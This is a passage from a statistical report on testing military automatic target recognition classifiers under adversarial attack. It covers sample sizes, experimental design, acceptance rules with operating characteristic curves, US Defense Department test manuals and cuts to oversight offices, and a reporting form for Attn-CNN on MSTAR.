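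Those simulations took V from a pilot of 2,000 clusters, which Hong and colleagues used only to get a stable value. Their example with smartphone data is closer to what an ATR tester would face. A pilot with three people gave an F1 score of 0.786, and the sample size calculation gave 23 people to show, with 90% power, that the score exceeded 0.755. The full test of 25 people gave no real evidence that it did. The standard error was about twice what the pilot had implied, and the gap to the benchmark had shrunk from 0.031 to 0.019. With those values, the same formula gives roughly 240 people. Hong and colleagues chose the benchmark to suit a small dataset and offer the example as an illustration, but it still shows that a very small pilot can lead testers to greatly underestimate how many people they need.

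A single arc can greatly change the number of arcs required, as the invented class with seven arcs of 16 chips shows. Its robust accuracy was 80.4% with a standard error of 8.0 points, so V is 0.72. The formula then gives about 26 arcs to show with 80% power that accuracy exceeds 70%. Without the worst arc in the data, it would have given four. A sensible planner would repeat the calculation with a larger V and a smaller gap, and fly enough arcs for the less favourable result.

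### Designed experiments

So far the test conditions have been left to chance or convenience. In a designed experiment, testers choose them deliberately so that they can find out from a limited number of images which conditions matter.

*Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, describes how testers commonly change one condition at a time. They image a baseline, such as a T72 on grass with its turret forward. They then turn the turret and image the tank again, return the turret to the front, add camouflage, and so on. They rarely test a tank with both a turned turret and camouflage, although an opponent may well present one.

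Higdon's example has three factors: turret rotation, camouflage and revetments (earthworks or walls that partly hide the vehicle). Changing one factor at a time takes four conditions, while a full factorial design tests all eight combinations. Higdon made up true detection rates for two algorithms, with the factors reinforcing one another's effects, and simulated 40 images per condition. Adding the separate losses from the one-at-a-time test gave predicted detection rates of 50% and 60% with all three factors present, but the true rates were 19% and 28%.

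A fractional design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. With three factors, it could test four of the eight combinations: the baseline and the three conditions with exactly two factors present. Each factor is then present in half of the images, which makes the estimate of its effect more precise. With seven factors, a one-at-a-time test needs four times as many images as a balanced design to estimate each effect equally well, provided the effects add up.

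Testing only some of the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In the four-condition design, the effect of turning the turret cannot be separated from any joint effect of camouflage and revetments. Seven factors give 128 combinations, with 7 single effects and 21 effects of pairs to estimate. Higdon proposes testing 16 of the combinations and says that they suffice for all of these effects, but 16 conditions allow only 15 comparisons. A good 16-condition design separates the single effects from the pair effects but leaves the pair effects mixed together in groups of three.

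Higdon's staged plan deals with part of this problem by testing 63 conditions instead of the 78,125 needed to cover every combination of seven factors at five levels each. It uses 16 conditions to find the factors that matter, 36 to study the four that remain and 11 to trace the curved effects of two of them.

The evidence for these designs in ATR comes entirely from simulation. Higdon varied the simulated truth 32 ways and measured how far each method's estimates fell from it. The one-at-a-time test had an average error of about 10 points. A full factorial design roughly halved that error, but it also used twice as many images. A fractional design with the same number of images as the one-at-a-time test reduced the error by only 0.6 points on average, which was not significant, though the fractional design did better when baseline accuracy was high. The case for fractional designs is therefore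 strongest when a tester expects conditions to reinforce one another and can run a second stage to resolve the ambiguities.

Each run also needs enough chips. The Department of Defense shows a missile-countermeasure test reaching 80% power with about 34 runs, assuming each effect is twice as large as the random variation between runs. If each run were a single chip, classified correctly 75% of the time, the random variation would be 43 percentage points, and an effect would have to be 87 points to meet that assumption. Each run in an ATR test should therefore be a group of chips, preferably from several arcs, and the analysis should treat the chips as clustered. Attacks are the easiest factor to include. Adding one takes more computing time but no more flights, because testers can run every attack on every chip.

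### When the number is out of reach

Many claims will still need more vehicles or campaigns than anyone will pay for. The cheapest remedy is to narrow the claim. One full circle of 360 chips supports a margin of about ±4.5 points if the claim covers only that vehicle, in its condition that day, averaged over all directions. A reader who applies the figure to other tanks is then assuming that they behave like this one.

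An author can also claim only the average accuracy over ten classes, which takes 288 independent images in total instead of 288 per class. The average is misleading if one class is much weaker than the rest. Nine classes at 80% and one at 30% average 75%, but an opponent who learns of the weak class can target it.

Pooling is a compromise between the average and separate classes. A hierarchical model moves each class's score part of the way towards the overall average:

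pooled estimate = w · R̂_c + (1 − w) · average, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between classes, and s is the standard error of one class's score. With 100 independent images per class, s is 4.3 points at 75% accuracy. If τ is 5 points, then w is 0.57 and the margin for a class shrinks from ±8.5 to ±6.4 points, as if the class had 175 images.

Pooling also assumes that the classes are similar enough to be draws from one distribution, which may not be true of a bulldozer among tanks. If nine classes have a true accuracy of 75% and the tenth has 60%, the pooled estimate for the tenth will average about 66%, and its interval will contain the true 60% only about half the time. Pooling thus does the most harm to the estimate for an unusually weak class, which is often the one a user most needs to know about. An author who pools should also report the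 unpooled scores. Pooling also does not correct for a campaign that was easier than usual for every class.

Simulated images can add conditions that nobody can afford to fly. The safest way to use them is to correct them with measured ones, much as a tester can correct cheap predictions with a few attacked images. SAMPLE's matched pairs make this possible. The estimate is

R̂ = average outcome over all simulated chips + average of (measured − simulated outcome) over the matched pairs

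The standard error is roughly √(D/n + R(1 − R)/N), where D is the share of pairs in which the two outcomes disagree, n is the number of pairs, R is the robust accuracy and N is the much larger number of simulated chips. With 100 independent measured chips and no simulation, the margin at 75% robust accuracy is ±8.5 points. Adding 10,000 simulated chips narrows it to ±4.5 points if 5% of pairs disagree and to ±6.3 if 10% do. If 25% disagree, the margin widens to ±9.8, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulation. The tester has to run the attack separately on the measured and simulated versions of each chip, because agreement on unaltered chips does not guarantee agreement under attack.

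This method assumes that the gap between simulated and measured outcomes is the same in the new conditions as in the matched pairs. If every pair comes from grassland, the correction gives no information about the simulator's accuracy in a city. The Department of Defense distinguishes random variation, which more runs reduce, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which they do not. For example, if a simulator uses the wrong echo for wet concrete, generating more chips will not correct the error.

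Testers sometimes justify a simulator by showing that its results do not differ significantly from the measured ones, but this proves very little when there are few measured chips. Suppose a model is tested on 30 pairs of simulated and measured chips, and its results disagree on only three pairs, where it gets the simulated chip right and the measured one wrong. The simulator overstates accuracy by 10 points, yet the exact p-value is 0.25. The Department of Defense notes that an ordinary significance test cannot prove agreement and refers readers to equivalence tests, which work like the noninferiority test but limit the difference in both directions. An equivalence test with a tight limit needs many measured chips, so a tester who turned to simulation because measured chips were scarce may not have enough to validate the simulator.

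## Using the figure in an acquisition decision

Anyone buying recognition software has to turn an estimate of robust accuracy into a yes or no. An acceptance rule does this by fixing the number of test images and the pass mark in advance. Suppose a contract calls for 75% robust accuracy on one vehicle type, and the test supplies 30 effective images, meaning as much information as 30 independent ones. The buyer accepts the model if it classifies at least 23 of the 30 correctly under attack, because 22 would be below 75%. A model with true robust accuracy R passes with probability

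P(pass) = sum over k from 23 to 30 of C(30, k) · R^k · (1 − R)^(30−k)

A model with an R of 75%, exactly what the contract requires, has a 51% chance of passing, so a supplier who meets the requirement exactly fails about half the time. A model with an R of 65%, ten points short, has a 12% chance of passing.

The buyer's risk is the probability of accepting a model whose true accuracy is unacceptably low, and the supplier's risk is the probability of rejecting one that is good enough. Neither can be calculated until the two parties agree on which accuracy levels count as too low and good enough. If 65% is too low and 75% is good enough, the buyer's risk is 12% and the supplier's risk is 49%.

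The operating characteristic curve gives the probability of passing at every true accuracy. The table shows points on it for three pass marks.

| True robust accuracy | 23 of 30 to pass | 25 of 30 to pass | 27 of 30 to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 65% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 28% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 75% | 51% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 76% | 43% | 12% |
| 85% | 93% | 71% | 32% |
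| 90% | 99% | 93% | 65% |

A perfect test would fail every model with a true accuracy below 75% and pass every model above it. With a pass mark of 23 correct out of 30 images, the probability of passing rises from 10% to 90% between true accuracies of about 64% and 84%, and within that range the result depends heavily on chance. More independent images narrow the range. With about 140 images and a pass mark of 99, the risk of passing a 65% model and the risk of failing a 75% model both drop to roughly 10%.

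### Requiring a lower confidence limit

A cautious buyer can apply the rule to the lower confidence limit instead of the score. A model that gets 23 of 30 right has a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 61%. If the contract requires a limit above 65%, the model needs 25 of 30, because 24 gives a limit slightly below 65%. The buyer's risk at 65% then falls from 12% to 2%, but the supplier's risk at 75% rises from 49% to 80%.

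If the limit has to exceed 75%, the pass mark is 27, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% still fails about a third of the time. Suppliers who understand this will build a much better model than the contract describes, raise their price to cover failed tests, or decline to bid. Moving the pass mark only shifts risk between buyer and supplier, so a buyer who wants to reduce the risk for both has to pay for more independent images.

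The right pass mark also depends on which models suppliers are likely to offer. The buyer's risk is the probability that a poor model is accepted, which differs from the probability that an accepted model is poor. Suppose half the models on offer have a true accuracy of 65% and half have 75%. With a pass mark of 23 out of 30, about 19% of the accepted models have the lower accuracy. If only one model in ten has the higher accuracy, that share rises to 68%, and raising the pass mark to 25 lowers it to about 50%.

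### Conditions that raise the buyer's risk

These probabilities hold only for 30 effective images, a thorough attack and a single attempt. A contract that specifies the test size in chips instead of effective images can badly understate the buyer's risk. Suppose the test uses 110 chips and the model has to get 83 right, again about 75%. If the chips were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would pass about 1% of the time. With a design effect of 3.7, the 110 chips are equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the same model would pass about 13% of the time.

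A weak attack has a similar effect. If a model's true robust accuracy is 60% but its accuracy under the weak attack is 68%, its probability of passing with at least 23 of 30 correct rises from 4% to 21%.

Retesting also favours the supplier. A model with a true accuracy of 65% has a 33% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. If the supplier retrains between attempts and sees which chips failed, the chance can be higher, and the final score no longer measures performance on new images. The contract should limit the number of attempts and require new images for each.

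The outcome can also depend on what the contract covers. Suppose it requires a lower limit above 70% for the average over ten vehicle types, and the supplier offers Attn-CNN, which scored 75.71% on 2,425 MSTAR chips. Treating the chips as independent gives a one-sided lower limit of 74.3%, and allowing for correlation within 30° sectors (ρ = 0.2) gives 72.5%, so the model passes either way. If the contract also covers other vehicles of these types at other sites, including the illustrative variances for campaigns and vehicles lowers the limit to 66%, and the model fails.

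### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of military systems that contain AI. Operational tests check whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests check its survivability and lethality. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the usual way to train ATR classifiers, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It gives no sample size or confidence level.

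The manual comes closest to specifying a sample size where it allows testers to enlarge the independent test set until it covers the conditions of use "with statistical significance". Significance describes a comparison, such as a score against a minimum, so testers can't calculate the number of images needed until someone chooses a minimum accuracy and the acceptable risks of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a system. The manual leaves these choices to each program, which should define in its requirements and test plans how the test set will grow.

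The manual is much firmer on independence. Testers must withhold an independent test set from the developers, and this set may share no instance with the training, validation or ordinary test data. That rules out MSTAR, whose chips are public. But a random split of chips from one flight would satisfy this rule, because banning shared instances doesn't prevent leakage from near-copies. The manual offers more protection by also requiring examples unlike the training data, though it again leaves the program to decide how unlike they must be. Test agencies have to define their own criteria for an adequate test, and the manual suggests measuring the similarity between test and training data as one of them.

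Live-fire testing must include evasion, the manual's term for deliberately deceiving an AI system. This includes the attacks used to measure robust accuracy. The manual doesn't set the strength of the attack or require a check that it works, so a short PGD run with a small pixel limit could satisfy it. It does direct test organisations to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data and the trained parameters, and a white-box attack is impossible without those parameters.

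Two provisions concern which model the figure describes. Test plans have to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and evaluations have to consider how compressing a model for other hardware affects it. A buyer of Attn-CNN for a small satellite would therefore need the robust accuracy of the compressed version, not the original.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still designing the system. It gives reasons why AI test results generalise poorly, including sensitivity to small changes in the input and a complex dependence on the training data. It recommends involving testers early, writing requirements that a test can check, and using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for verifying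 software, alongside physical tests. A test could check a requirement for 75% accuracy under a stated threat model, with a pass mark and both risks specified, but not a requirement for "robust recognition".

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act without continuous human control. It lists adversarial testing among its recommended methods, and data adequacy and test coverage among the unsolved problems. It describes itself as "not a directive", so a buyer who wants to hold a supplier to any of its advice has to write it into the contract.

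### How much testing is enough

The lack of a number partly reflects the state of the field. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a National Academies committee, examines how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests AI. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the committee that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. He also asked how much testing is enough. The committee found that the office had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI for the whole department. The manual provided that guidance in December 2024 but did not answer the official's question.

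The National Academies committee wrote that the answer depends as much on the end user as on the developers and testers. An operating characteristic curve lets users take part by stating which accuracy would be useless to them, which would be good enough, and how often they could tolerate accepting a useless model or rejecting a good enough one. A statistician can then work out how many independent images the test needs.

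The committee also agreed with the test office that systems capable of lethal effects need a new operational test before each substantive update reaches the field. This is sensible, but one program may then run many acceptance tests. If each of five successive versions has a true accuracy of 65%, there is a 48% chance that at least one meets a pass mark of 23 correct out of 30. A program that expects frequent updates therefore needs a stricter pass mark or more images per test than one that expects a single test.

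### Who checks the tests

The rules appear to have changed little. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still included the manual in July 2026 and showed no amendments. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, shows no replacement for the AI guidebook in its entries up to April 2026. The log is weaker evidence because it omits the autonomous systems guidebook.

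In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual and approves exceptions to it for the programs it oversees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

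GAO's tables show 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress cite the same audit for a starting figure of 126 positions. They add that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route, so the office would probably not review a recognition system bought that way.

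Outsiders can also see less of the office's work now. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon defends the staff cuts as a way to save money.

The manual assigns guidance on AI testing methods to a different office, that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in 2026. Its head has said that existing programs will continue, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's website named only two officials. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's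 ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Pentagon also planned, as of March 2026, to revise its policies on weapons testing, according to GAO. For now, a program manager can't count on a specialist at headquarters to notice a missing interval or a weak attack, and would do better to require an interval and checks on the attack in the contract.

### A missile detector at a new angle

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that did well in a narrow test under ideal conditions. Its first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The program failed when the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One reported the case in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success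 Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated it in a news summary.

Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while reporting 90% confidence in its answers. That 90% was the program's own rating, not a measured success rate or the confidence level of an interval. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for recognising targets.

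The public account gives no number of images, so nobody can put an interval around the 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. The test also involved no attacker. Even so, the case shows how much an acceptance test depends on the choice of images. A program that is right 25% of the time has less than one chance in a hundred million of getting 23 of 30 independent images right, but the same program could easily have passed a test limited to the familiar sensor and angle.

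### A one-page reporting form

A supplier can put most of what a buyer needs on one page. The form below covers Attn-CNN's robust accuracy on MSTAR. "Inferred" marks entries taken from the public dataset or worked out by arithmetic, and a dash marks information that Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not report.

| Entry | What to write | Attn-CNN on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model, vehicles and conditions the figure covers | This trained, unpruned model on ten individual vehicles at 15° depression (inferred) |
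| Result | Successes, chips and percentage | 75.71%; 1,836 of 2,425 (count inferred) |
| Threat model | Limit on changes and attacker's knowledge | L∞ limit of 8/255; attacker knows every parameter |
| Attack | Method, steps, step size, starting points | PGD, 20 steps of 2/255, starting from the unaltered chip |
| Attack checks | More steps and restarts, other attacks, test on a known weakness | One attack with one starting point |
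| Chips | Number per class | 195–274 (inferred) |
| Arcs | Number, width and estimated ρ | 120 sectors of 30° covering the full circle (inferred); ρ: – |
| Vehicles | Number per class, with serial numbers | One per class (inferred); serial numbers: – |
| Campaigns | Number, with sites and dates | One, from the 1990s (inferred) |
| Overlap with training data | Shared vehicles, ground and angles | Same vehicles on the same ground, 2° apart in depression (inferred) |
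| Interval | Method, confidence level and clusters | – |
| Training runs | Number of seeds and spread of scores | – |
| Selection history | Versions tried and images used to choose | Validation set for pruned versions; source of its chips: – |
| Outcomes | File with one row per chip | – |
| Acceptance rule | Minimum accuracy, pass mark and both risks, fixed before the test | Not applicable to a research result |

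Wickramasinghe and colleagues could fill most of the dashes without a new flight, but the entries for vehicles and campaigns would stay at one.

The pruned versions would need a longer selection history. After each pruning step, Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran PGD on "a small evaluation dataset" and stopped once the loss of robust accuracy exceeded the allowed 3.8 points. If that dataset held 200 independent chips and pruning changed the outcome on 13.5% of them, the standard error of the measured loss would be 2.6 points, so chance could easily determine when the pruning stopped. A buyer would need to know the dataset's size to judge whether the chosen version's true loss was within the limit.
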